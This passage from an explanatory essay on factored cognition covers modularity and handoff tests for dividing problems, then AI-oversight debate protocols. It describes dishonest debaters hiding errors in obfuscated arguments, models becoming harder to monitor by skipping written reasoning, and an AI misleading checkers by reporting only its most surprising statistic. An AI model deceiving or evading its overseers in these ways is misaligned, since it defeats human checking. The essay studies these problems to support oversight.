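Once the links are on record, a program can search for the groups. The usual measure of success is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would be expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{A} \left[ \frac{e(A)}{m} - \left(\frac{\text{vol}(A)}{2m}\right)^2 \right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links, $e(A)$ is the number of those links inside group $A$, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the number of link ends in that group. With two groups, the score can't exceed 0.5. The first festival scores $20/23 - 1/2$, or 0.37, and the second scores 0.09.

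Another approach uses the rates of change that separated the rooms from the cubicles in Simon's building. Treat every link as a wall that lets some heat through, and spread the links evenly within each group and evenly between the groups. The rates (the eigenvalues of the network) are then:

| Crossing links | Share of links | Modularity | Rate between groups | Rate within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
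| 3 | 13% | 0.37 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 41% | 0.09 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

In the first festival, differences within groups fade about five times as fast as the difference between groups. In the second, they fade only about one and a half times as fast, so there is hardly any gap between the slow rate and the fast ones. The number of slow rates also indicates how many groups to look for.

One can also use the eigenvalues to prove that no good division exists. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) explains that no division of a network can have a modularity above a limit that depends on the network's eigenvalues. When every decision has equally many links, one finds this limit by dividing each rate except the zero rate by the average number of marks per row and taking the largest distance from 1. For the second festival, the rates become 0.82 and 1.20, so no division can have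 a modularity above 0.20. For the first, the limit is 0.74, which rules out very little.

A high score is much harder to interpret, because random networks can have one too. McDiarmid and Skerman describe how a large random network's best score is close to 1 if the average node has at most about one link, and falls towards zero as the number of links per node grows. Programs that maximise modularity also almost always find some groups. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), maximising modularity produced at least two groups in every network of ten or more nodes, including networks whose links had been shuffled.

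Whether the groups arose by chance matters when the matrix is incomplete, as it usually is. A program that finds groups in random marks has fitted them to the links people happened to record, and the links they missed are likely to cross between groups much more often than the recorded ones. If the matrix is complete and few links cross, the division is useful even if the groups arose by chance.

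*Community detection in graphs* (2009) recommends comparing the best score for dividing a network with the best scores for random networks that have the same size and similar numbers of links per node. Comparing it with a random division of the same network is not enough, because such a division scores below zero on average, so almost any division looks good by comparison. It also helps to use a method that can leave a network undivided. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) found that one such method, Infomap, always put every node of a 1,000-node random network into one group unless the network had few links.

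Modularity can also miss small groups. Suppose two groups with 20 links each have one link between them and none to the rest of a network of 1,000 links. The division with the highest score merges them, because together they have fewer than $\sqrt{2 \times 1000}$ (about 45) links. If the link between them was a mistake, deleting it makes the best division separate them. A single wrong link can therefore change the recommended division, even though it changes the best score by less than 0.002.

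### When one link decides everything

All these methods can fail if one link matters much more than the others. Suppose the only link between the festival's two groups is a shared budget of £100,000. Money spent on the site can't be spent on the programme, so one expensive choice could force changes to all the other decisions, even though a simple count of links would suggest that the problem divides almost perfectly.

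Fixing each group's budget first would let the two solvers work separately, but the split has to be sensible. Suppose a basic site costs £40,000 and a good one £70,000, while a basic programme costs £30,000 and one with a famous headliner £60,000. If each solver gets £50,000, both have to choose the basic option, and £30,000 goes unspent. Giving £70,000 to the site and £30,000 to the programme would pay for the good site, and a split of £40,000 and £60,000 would pay for the headliner. If nobody knows the prices beforehand, each solver can return both options with their costs, and someone else can choose a combination.

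Fixing a shared decision first works best when somebody has the authority to make it, when a slightly wrong choice does little harm, and when few other links remain afterwards. The last condition is easy to test by deleting that decision from the matrix and looking for groups again. Someone who looked only at modularity could miss this opportunity. If twenty decisions all depend on one budget but not on each other, the network has a modularity of zero, the same score as a network with no groups. Once the budget for each is fixed, the twenty decisions are independent.

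Ordinary matrices also represent a shared budget awkwardly, as many links between pairs. *Hypermodularity and community detection in hypergraphs* (2024) extends the modularity score to links that join more than two things. Connected random networks of this kind never scored above 0.2, so 0.2 can serve as a rough threshold for real groups.

Eppinger and colleagues describe two firms that designed nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors but treated one such link differently. One firm designed the casing, wiring and optics together, which took five to ten rounds of changes and up to six months before it could make a prototype. The other left the wiring out of this loop and built its first prototype, with untidy wiring, after two rounds and a few weeks. Its final product was also better. Leaving the wiring out worked because the wiring depended on the casing and optics much more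 than they depended on it, and because the casing and optics designers already knew the basic constraints on wiring. The firms may have differed in many other ways, but the case shows that engineers can sometimes safely ignore a link that looks essential.

### Changing one answer

A perturbation test measures the effects of links between parts rather than counting the links. Starting from a complete draft solution, someone changes one part's answer to another plausible value, checks which other answers must change, and repeats this for each part. *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*, an introduction to the DSM method, describes a matrix for the same purpose, in which a mark means that changing one component causes a change in another.

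If the festival's headliner cancels, the stage, the power supply, the other acts, the timetable and the advertising may all have to change. The first two belong to the site group. A larger stage might then force a new layout, even though the layout has no direct link to the headliner. Changing the advertising directly affects only the timetable. The programme solver could therefore revise the advertising freely but should settle the headliner early.

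Indirect effects can make a project much longer than you would expect from its list of links. Eppinger and colleagues describe a model in which all tasks proceed at once and each creates a certain amount of rework for the others. Suppose that, for every link in the festival matrix, a full round of work on one task causes 20% of the other to be redone, and that every decision has the average number of links. The total work is then 2.4 times the first round with three crossing links, and 6.7 times with 14. If each link causes 25% instead, the festival with three crossing links takes 3.6 times the first round, but the one with 14 never finishes, because each round creates more rework than the last.

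A complete test of eight decisions means checking 56 ordered pairs, and each check may require a solver to redo some work. The result also depends on which changes people try. Spending an extra £500 on advertising might affect nothing else, but an extra £20,000 could mean losing the headliner. Rare links are easier to miss. If only one of the 1,000 sentences in the second half of a contract affects the first half, changing 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of including it. Changing one part at a time would also have missed the pairs of kernel files that failed only when Claude's compiler handled both.

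### Comparing a note with the full history

A paired test shows whether a partly finished task can be handed to another solver. One solver continues with the full history, and another starts from a note. Both do the same next piece of work, and someone compares the results. Unlike the matrix, this test can be run without knowing the dependencies.

Anchan and Sen measured their handoff cost this way on 100 ledgers. With the full history, the model got 5.2% of the scored steps wrong. With notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens, it got 3.2%, 2.0% and 1.8% wrong. The model did better with notes because its context was much shorter. The handoff cost appeared only after Anchan and Sen corrected for length.

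The uncorrected comparison shows whether to hand off at that point. The corrected one shows whether the note left out something useful, but it is hard to measure precisely. With 100 ledgers, the plausible range for the loss from handing off ran from −0.10 to 0.18. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, narrowing the range to about 0.02 either way would take roughly 5,000 ledgers. That is affordable for short automatic tasks (the whole experiment, with 40,600 calls to the model, cost about ten dollars) but not for projects that take months.

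Success rates alone can also hide a bad handoff. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave the unfinished code to a new agent. Some of the new agents received only the code, while others also received the full record of earlier work or a note. When the same model took over its own work, the results were:

| What the new agent received | Tasks solved | Median actions and tool results |
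|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Code and full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Code and summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Code and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

The agents with only the code solved almost as many tasks but did about twice as much work, because they had to rediscover what the first agent had learned. A paired test should therefore measure effort as well as success.

The test is also misleading if the two solvers differ in ability. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a weaker model start a programming task and a stronger one finish it. For a pair of GPT models, passing on the full history recovered 36% of the difference in success rate between them, while passing on only the edited files recovered 84%. When the stronger model went first, removing the history reduced the share from 79% to 53%. A full history can contain bad ideas as well as useful facts,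 so a note that produces better results than the full history may still omit something the next solver needs.

### Warning signs during the work

People who skip these tests may still notice that a division is going badly. If solvers can talk to each other, one sign is repeated requests for clarification, as at the instrument firm that spent six months negotiating between casing, wiring and optics. One request may only mean that a subquestion was badly worded, but if every answer leads to another request, the parts are probably strongly coupled.

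Solvers who can't ask questions tend to repeat work. KC and Budathoki list repeated tests, needless rereading of files and confusion about the previous agent's intentions as signs of a poor handoff. A bad time to divide the work is just after the first agent has responded to a failed test. Agents that received only the code needed the most steps at that point, because nothing in the files showed what had failed or why the code had changed.

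Another sign is that the answers are correct separately but inconsistent together. For example, when an engineer first put together the modules of Intel's Itanium chip, the chip was too big. Combining rough answers early can reveal such conflicts before each solver has polished its own part.

Notes that grow as long as the work itself suggest a wide interface between the parts of a problem. Some players in Ought's relay spent all ten of their minutes reading documents that earlier players had left. In the coding experiment, by contrast, a structured note added about 2,800 characters to the typical starting prompt, while the full record added about 80,000. The note still provided about three-quarters of the record's saving in effort for one model, and between a third and a half for two others. Evidently much of what the next agent needed, though not all of it, fit in a short note. A long note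 can also just be badly written, which one can test by asking for a shorter one and checking whether the next solver does any worse.

One sign that a problem may not divide is that its subquestions merely restate it. The automatic frameworks that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested often produced such subquestions, even though an expert had found an excellent way to divide one of the tasks. Signs like this cannot prove that a problem has no good division, because a bad division of a divisible problem produces them too.

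### When the parts depend on the viewpoint

Sometimes several ways of dividing a system look reasonable but cut across each other. The philosopher William Wimsatt studied this problem in biology, starting with *Complexity and Organization* (1974), which takes up Simon's account of complex systems. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) explains that an organism's functions map onto its anatomical parts in complicated ways. A system is descriptively complex if different perspectives divide it into different parts. It is interactionally complex if causes also run between the parts identified from one perspective and those identified from another.

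Several doctors planning treatment for a patient with heart and kidney disease could divide the work by organ or by drug. If they divide it by organ, a drug chosen for the heart may harm the kidneys. If they divide it by drug, each doctor has to consider both organs, and two drugs may affect the same one. A matrix of organs or a matrix of drugs could look easy to divide on its own, because the dependencies that cause trouble are between drugs and organs.

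Wimsatt quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who contrasted engineered circuits, whose parts people can study in isolation, with evolved systems, whose parts "are not even obviously separable". Engineered systems can also look different from different viewpoints. Eppinger and colleagues built a matrix of tasks from a company's process documents and a matrix of parameters from interviews with engineers. The two matrices gave very different results, although they also described different car parts. The parameter matrix lacked some of the wider context, and some of the most important loops in the brake design came from managers' decisions about time and budget.

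This suggests a test that requires only one more matrix. Two people with different specialities each list the parts and links independently. If their groups match, the division is probably safe from this problem. If they don't, someone should look for links between the two lists before handing out any work.

### How people choose their own subproblems

People usually solve puzzles without a matrix. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues studied how people choose what to think about next in Minesweeper, a game in which numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares contain mines. In their model, a player starts with one number and lists the arrangements of mines it allows, then considers another number and crosses out the arrangements it rules out. New numbers also bring in new squares, so the list can grow too long to remember, and the player loses some of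 the possibilities.

The model player therefore weighs the expected information gain from the next number against the expected forgetting and the time the step will take. If no step seems worthwhile, it drops the subproblem and starts elsewhere. The memory limit that best fitted human play was 13.8 bits. By the model's measure, storing the fact that two of four hidden squares contain mines takes 13.0 bits, just under the limit, but the same fact about two of five squares takes 25.9 bits.

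In the first experiment, 103 people (after exclusions) solved the squares in an order the researchers chose. They were less accurate at first when the order demanded more of memory. Those who could see the squares they had already dealt with started at about the same level as those who couldn't, but did better as the game went on. A sequence of small subproblems can thus begin well and get harder if earlier results don't remain visible.

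In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order and could see only nine squares at a time. They got 92% of the squares right on average, and a model with limited memory predicted their play far better than one with unlimited memory. A model that didn't account for its own likely forgetting also predicted their play much less well. So people seem to notice when a subproblem is becoming too large and move on before they lose track. A solver in factored cognition could also report that a subproblem is becoming too large, for example by replying that the number of possibilities keeps growing. But Minesweeper players can look up every constraint on the board, so the experiments don't show how well people judge a problem whose constraints are unknown.

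### What no test can find

A program may fail to find a good division even when one exists. Finding the division with the highest modularity means searching a vast number of combinations, so programs rely on rules of thumb, as *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) points out. Treewidth has the same difficulty, since even estimating it closely is intractable in general. The limit from the eigenvalues avoids the search, but it applies only to modularity and only to the links in the matrix, so it doesn't rule out a good division if someone describes the problem differently.

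A matrix can't show a dependency that nobody has noticed. Eppinger and colleagues observe that interactions between subsystems in large projects are often poorly understood and "rarely known in advance". The carmaker whose thinner steel bonnet resonated with the engine could not have marked the link between the two, because its engineers didn't know why their usual methods had worked. A perturbation test on a prototype might have revealed the link, but asking each engineer which answers would have to change probably would not have.

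A paired test can detect that something is missing without identifying it, because the solver with only a note will do worse than the other solver. But it detects only the dependencies that matter in the cases people try. For example, a hundred ordinary contracts can pass the test without any sign that the next one has a cancelling clause on page 90.

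## Can a solution be checked in parts if it was not found in parts?

People can sometimes check a solution piece by piece even though nobody could have found it that way. A supervisor deciding whether to accept a strong model's answer needs to divide only the check, not the search that produced it. That requires only the weaker form of the factored cognition hypothesis, that a suitable tree of claims exists.

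Formal proofs are the clearest case. Here is a proof that the square of an odd number is odd:

| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n = 2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$ | $n$ is odd |
| 2 | $n^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1$ | line 1 |
| 3 | $n^2 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$ | line 2 |
| 4 | $n^2$ is odd | line 3 |

If each line of a proof follows from the line before it, someone checking line 3 needs to see only line 2 and can assume it is correct, because whoever checks line 2 will notice any error there. A proof of 100,000 lines could therefore be split among 100,000 people working at the same time, even if its author needed ten years to find it.

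Checking divides well because a finished solution leaves no choices open, so no part of the check has to wait for a choice made in another. In a puzzle with 100 switches and many rules that each mention three of them, finding a setting that obeys every rule may be infeasible if the network of rules has a high treewidth. But once somebody proposes a setting, each checker can take one rule and look at three switches. The opposite claim, that no setting obeys every rule, is much harder to check because it may have no short proof.

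### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI model helped settle a famous mathematical question, the Jacobian conjecture, with an answer of this kind. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point by formulas such as $(x, y) \to (x + y^2,\ y)$. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from the slopes of its formulas, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map, $(u, v) \to (u - v^2,\ v)$, moves every point back. The conjecture is that such a second map exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

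Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a short social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

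The map has three formulas in three variables, so it has nine slopes, which the determinant combines into six products. Different people could calculate the slopes and the products, and another could add up the products and confirm that only a constant remains. Finding two different points that the map sends to the same place is enough to show that it has no inverse. A few lines of code verify the counterexample in *Jacobian conjecture solution*, and Ramos and colleagues' machine-checked verification has the same date as the announcement. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that the map is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

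The check doesn't depend on how Claude found the map, and it doesn't explain the map. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not the numbers that multiply them.

Supervisors may have to rely on such checks more often, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects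 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so the ability will probably keep growing.

Ought hoped to supervise systems by reading their steps, which is impossible if a system doesn't write any. But the system can still write an argument for its answer afterwards, and people can check that argument in parts.

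### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to check arguments too long for anyone to read. Two AI systems argue about a question in short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true, useful information. In the recursive form of debate, one system, the prover, defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims. The other, the challenger, picks a subclaim to dispute, and the prover divides that one further. They continue until they reach a claim the judge can check directly.

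Suppose the prover says that 351 × 5019 is 1,761,679, which is ten too high. It has to offer subclaims that add up to this total, so at least one must be false. It might say that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700, that 50 × 5019 is 250,960, and that 1 × 5019 is 5,019. The challenger picks 50 × 5019. The prover divides it into 50 × 5000 = 250,000 and 50 × 19 = 960, and the challenger picks 50 × 19. The judge works out that 50 × 19 is 950, so the prover loses.

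As an argument grows, the debaters and the judge have to deal with a smaller share of it. If every claim rests on ten subclaims and there are six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom. The debaters state only 60 subclaims along one path, and the judge has to decide only one.

Honesty wins only under certain conditions. A prover with a right answer must be able to support it with true subclaims, down to claims the judge can confirm. A challenger facing a wrong answer must be able to tell, at every level, which subclaim is false. Someone must also check that the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim above them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds that the two systems must have equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, and that one of them must be truthful, which may be unrealistic.

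The challenger in the multiplication example can find the false subclaim because it can do the arithmetic. The original theory extended this to much harder problems by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dropped that assumption, but its debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short.

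### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a wrong answer rests on a million steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one fails. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which step fails. If the argument branches ten ways at each of six levels, a challenger who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the bad step. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. The judge would also find nothing wrong in a sound argument of the same length, and a dishonest challenger could insist that it contained an error somewhere.

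A debater can know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. For example, a quick test can show that a 617-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest prover can say that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains one. The challenger knows this is false, but picking the right range at every level would mean finding a factor, which nobody can do in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more about the physics debates, in which honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

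A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the debater defends a wrong answer with five independent subclaims chosen this way, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is false.

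Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had 20 to 30 claims when less than half of the tree had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. If a conclusion requires 60 independent claims to all be true, a judge has to be 99.8% sure of each claim to be 90% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it.

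### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by no longer requiring the second system to find the error. This system, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is, and the prover has to show where those estimates are wrong:

1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover starts with a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimate agrees with its answer.
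2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it named, and loses if the difference is in the other direction. The estimator's score is the opposite.
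5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the computer's draw.

Suppose an answer rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator assigns the answer no chance of being right. It assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, because exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it gets no benefit from hiding an error that it can't find either.

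An honest prover can struggle to expose a dishonest estimator when all ten subclaims are true. The estimator can give the same numbers, 0% for the answer and 90% for each subclaim, which makes it completely wrong about the answer but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. If it does this at each of six levels, it needs to give each claim at the bottom only a one-in-a-million chance of being false, which leaves the prover with almost no error to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues increase the stakes from level to level to make up for such shrinking errors, but this works only if the errors don't shrink too fast.

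They state this requirement as a stability condition. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_q)$ be the correct true-or-false answers to the $q$ subclaims, and let $M(z)$ be the answer to the main claim that follows from them. The division is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every probability distribution over possible answers $z'$ with

$$P[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

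it is also true that

$$P[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Under the definition, if the estimate for each subclaim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting estimate for the main claim must be off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold for every division that could come up in the debate. An earlier definition used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error.

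If ten subclaims must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. If a claim needs support from only a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

An honest prover with a stable argument of $d$ levels can expect a score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. Against a good estimator, a prover that answers only a fraction of questions correctly can expect at most about that fraction of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, even if its arguments are unstable. Training on the score should therefore favour correct answers. But the computation the theorem allows the estimator includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims.

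The condition also excludes some sound arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate the less precise ones. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions recursively.

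### Is stability the same as near-decomposability?

Near-decomposability limits how much a small disturbance in one part affects the other parts, while stability limits how much it affects the conclusion.

A problem can therefore meet either condition without the other. The parts of a long multiplication don't affect each other at all, yet the answer is as unstable as possible, because one wrong product makes the total wrong. Ordinary debate still works, since the challenger can find the mistake. By contrast, 99 medical studies might all depend on the same instrument and so be right or wrong together. This strong coupling doesn't make a two-thirds majority of them any less stable, because the definition of stability allows errors in any combination.

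Stability is also stricter about rare links. In the contract whose page 90 cancels a right granted on page 4, the two halves are almost unrelated on average. But the claim that nothing in the second half cancels the right depends on every sentence there, so if that half has 1,000 sentences, $\rho$ is 1,000. Simon's comparison with heat is most misleading for this kind of link, and stability detects it.

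### Is there a way around the condition?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in the theory of computation, and used this to design a simpler debate. The prover divides a claim and says which subclaims are true. The challenger calculates $\rho$ for that division, and the prover loses at once if $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

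If the original answer is wrong, the challenger catches the prover with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ levels. Suppose each claim rests on 99 subclaims and there are three levels:

| What the claim needs | Subclaims the prover calls true | $\rho$ | Debates per catch, at most, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 | 99 | 99 | 970,299 |
| A majority | 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| A majority | 66 | 3.9 | 59 |
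| A majority | 99 | 2.0 | 8 |

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee covers each question instead of an average over many, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Neither guarantee shows that training will find the honest strategies.

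Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, so no such protocol can do much better. This result gives formal support to Barnes and Christiano's informal conclusion, though a protocol might still avoid the limit by using more knowledge of how people judge.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a similar limit for a single prover with no opponent. If a result depends on every judgement behind it, a person may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues showed that a person can spot-check a result that stays the same when a small share of those judgements are wrong. For example, if the result stays the same with up to 5% of them wrong, sixty random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error whenever more than 5% are wrong, however many judgements there are. They also suggest making results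 more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help with the factoring example, because none of those people could find the factor.

### Judgements that resist checking by parts

An engineer can check in parts whether a bridge design carries the required load and stays within budget. It is much harder to check in parts whether the design is good overall, or better than the alternatives. In Marengo and Dosi's example with three choices, three checkers who each considered changing one choice would all approve the second-best design, because reaching the best one requires changing two choices together.

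Judgements about research directions are also hard to check in parts, because they often rely on experience that experts can't fully put into words. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more claims than they can support with an argument a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept after seeing it work in many cases, and an argument without that concept may be so long that even the expert couldn't find an error in it. Judges in Ought's film-review experiment also rejected some true claims because the evidence for them was indirect or ambiguous. But film reviews and physics questions provide only indirect evidence about designs and research directions.

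An argument can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters exploited this, and added a question to each round about which answer the claims together better supported. This works when the judge can read all the claims in a round, but not when the prover misleads by leaving something out. Li and colleagues describe an AI system that calculates hundreds of statistics about different groups of people and reports the most surprising one. With 200 groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about ten would look significant by chance alone. Someone who checked the data, the formula and the arithmetic behind the reported result would find no mistake. If the system had to register every analysis before seeing the data, a checker could compare that list with the finished paper and see that it left out 199 analyses.

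## Does every hard problem have a usable division?

A division that helps people check a finished answer may not help them find one. Factored cognition in its original form needs divisions that solvers can find for themselves, on problems that nobody has solved yet. Ought gave some general reasons to hope that enough problems have such divisions.

### Any algorithm will run

Solvers who can ask subquestions and pass pointers can carry out any computation. Ought argues that they can do this by acting as an interpreter, a program that reads another program and follows it one instruction at a time. One solver reads an instruction, asks a helper to carry it out, and passes on a pointer to the result. So if the system can't solve a problem that some program could solve, the solvers must have failed to come up with the program in short steps, because they could have run it.

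This is correct, but it shows little about problems of practical size. A laptop can run a billion instructions in about a second, while a solver who took one minute for each would need about 1,900 years of work. Ought accepted this amount of work because it expected that a trained model would eventually imitate the answers of the whole tree without anyone running it. It also expected this kind of imitation to be difficult in some subjects.

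The argument also covers computations that nobody would want. A tree could search for a proof by checking every possible string of symbols. Each step would be trivial, but with 50 symbols there are about $10^{340}$ strings of 200 characters. Another tree could work through a neural network with one multiplication per workspace and give exactly the network's answers, but no solver would know why they were right. Ought wanted pieces that are meaningful in themselves, so that people can supervise them, and universality doesn't provide that.

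### Asking how to divide

Ought's better reason for hope is that a solver can get help finding a good division. The solver can ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receive a pointer to approach #2, and then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. A larger budget for the first question might lead to a completely different approach. A solver can also ask how to look for approaches.

Prize Strings, the attendance puzzle from Ought's relay, shows why this could work. The puzzle is easy once someone thinks of tracking six cases, so it would make sense to spend most of the budget on asking how to count the records. But at some level a solver has to suggest an approach without asking anyone. If finding a way to look for approaches is as hard as finding an approach, adding a level doesn't help.

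Harth doubted that solvers could get this kind of advice when they need it. A chess player may have to study several lines of play before noticing that the opponent's bishop is the main problem and asking how to deal with it. A solver who wants advice halfway through has to ask how to proceed given everything learned so far, and conveying all of that requires a wide interface.

### Does ordinary thinking already work by division?

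Harth nevertheless conjectured that ordinary thinking is a kind of factored cognition. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head may start with 10 × 17. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. Both make progress by asking themselves smaller questions. If Harth is right, any problem that a person has solved by thinking it through has been divided at least once.

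It doesn't follow that a tree of solvers could divide it too. Harth compares a person who thinks for a hundred years with a solver who has one hour and a tree of helpers. Both divide the problem, but the person can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer can improve the next question. In Harth's simple model, every answer increases the thinker's understanding by a fraction $c$, so $t$ answers multiply it by

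$$(1 + c)^t$$

Suppose the helpers work thoroughly, so $c$ is 0.1, and the solver has time for 50 questions. The solver's understanding grows 117-fold. The lone thinker spends only seconds on each question and gets a thousandth as much from it, so the lone thinker needs about 47,700 questions to reach the same point. After a million questions, the lone thinker's understanding has grown by a factor of more than $10^{43}$.

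That number isn't realistic, since nobody's understanding grows by a fixed percentage per question for a hundred years. The model also leaves out that the helpers alternate between asking and answering. But the solver above them receives only what fits into their answers. If a helper finds something more important than the question it was asked, it may not report the finding.

Harth also points out that people who are stuck usually want a new way to look at the whole problem, rather than help with a subproblem they have already identified. Harth suspects that finding the next subproblem may be most of the work of thinking, and this seems to be the hardest part to divide.

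### Good interfaces are scarce

Wentworth's case against factored cognition starts with how much people pay for interfaces. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* retells the design writer Don Norman's story of a fridge with two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". One control set the fridge's only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either one changed both temperatures. In another example, a designer and an engineer argued for half an hour about moving one item to the top of a web page. They disagreed about whether everything else had to move, because the designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

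Tax accountants, contract lawyers and programmers are paid largely to translate what people want into the terms of a complicated system. Wentworth takes their pay as evidence that good interfaces to complex systems are hard to make.

In a 2022 post, Wentworth applied this view to factored cognition, warning readers that the post was a one-sided rant and harsher than a considered judgement would be. In the discussion, Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide problems well, and was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems involving the real world. But a plan that divides a large problem completely relies on many subproblems, and a single one that people can't divide may ruin the result. If a plan had 100 necessary subproblems and each had an independent 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them were divisible would be about 37%.

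This calculation assumes that there is only one route to the answer and that an indivisible subproblem makes the plan fail. But solvers may find another division that avoids the subproblem, or they can give it to one solver who has a week instead of 15 minutes. An indivisible subproblem ruins the plan only if no available solver can handle it whole.

People also develop better interfaces over time. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business cites a car's simplified controls, which let almost anyone drive without understanding the engine. It reports Miton and Jackson's argument that many technologies would never have evolved without such ways of distributing thinking. But like IBM's design rules, such an interface is worth developing because people reuse it.

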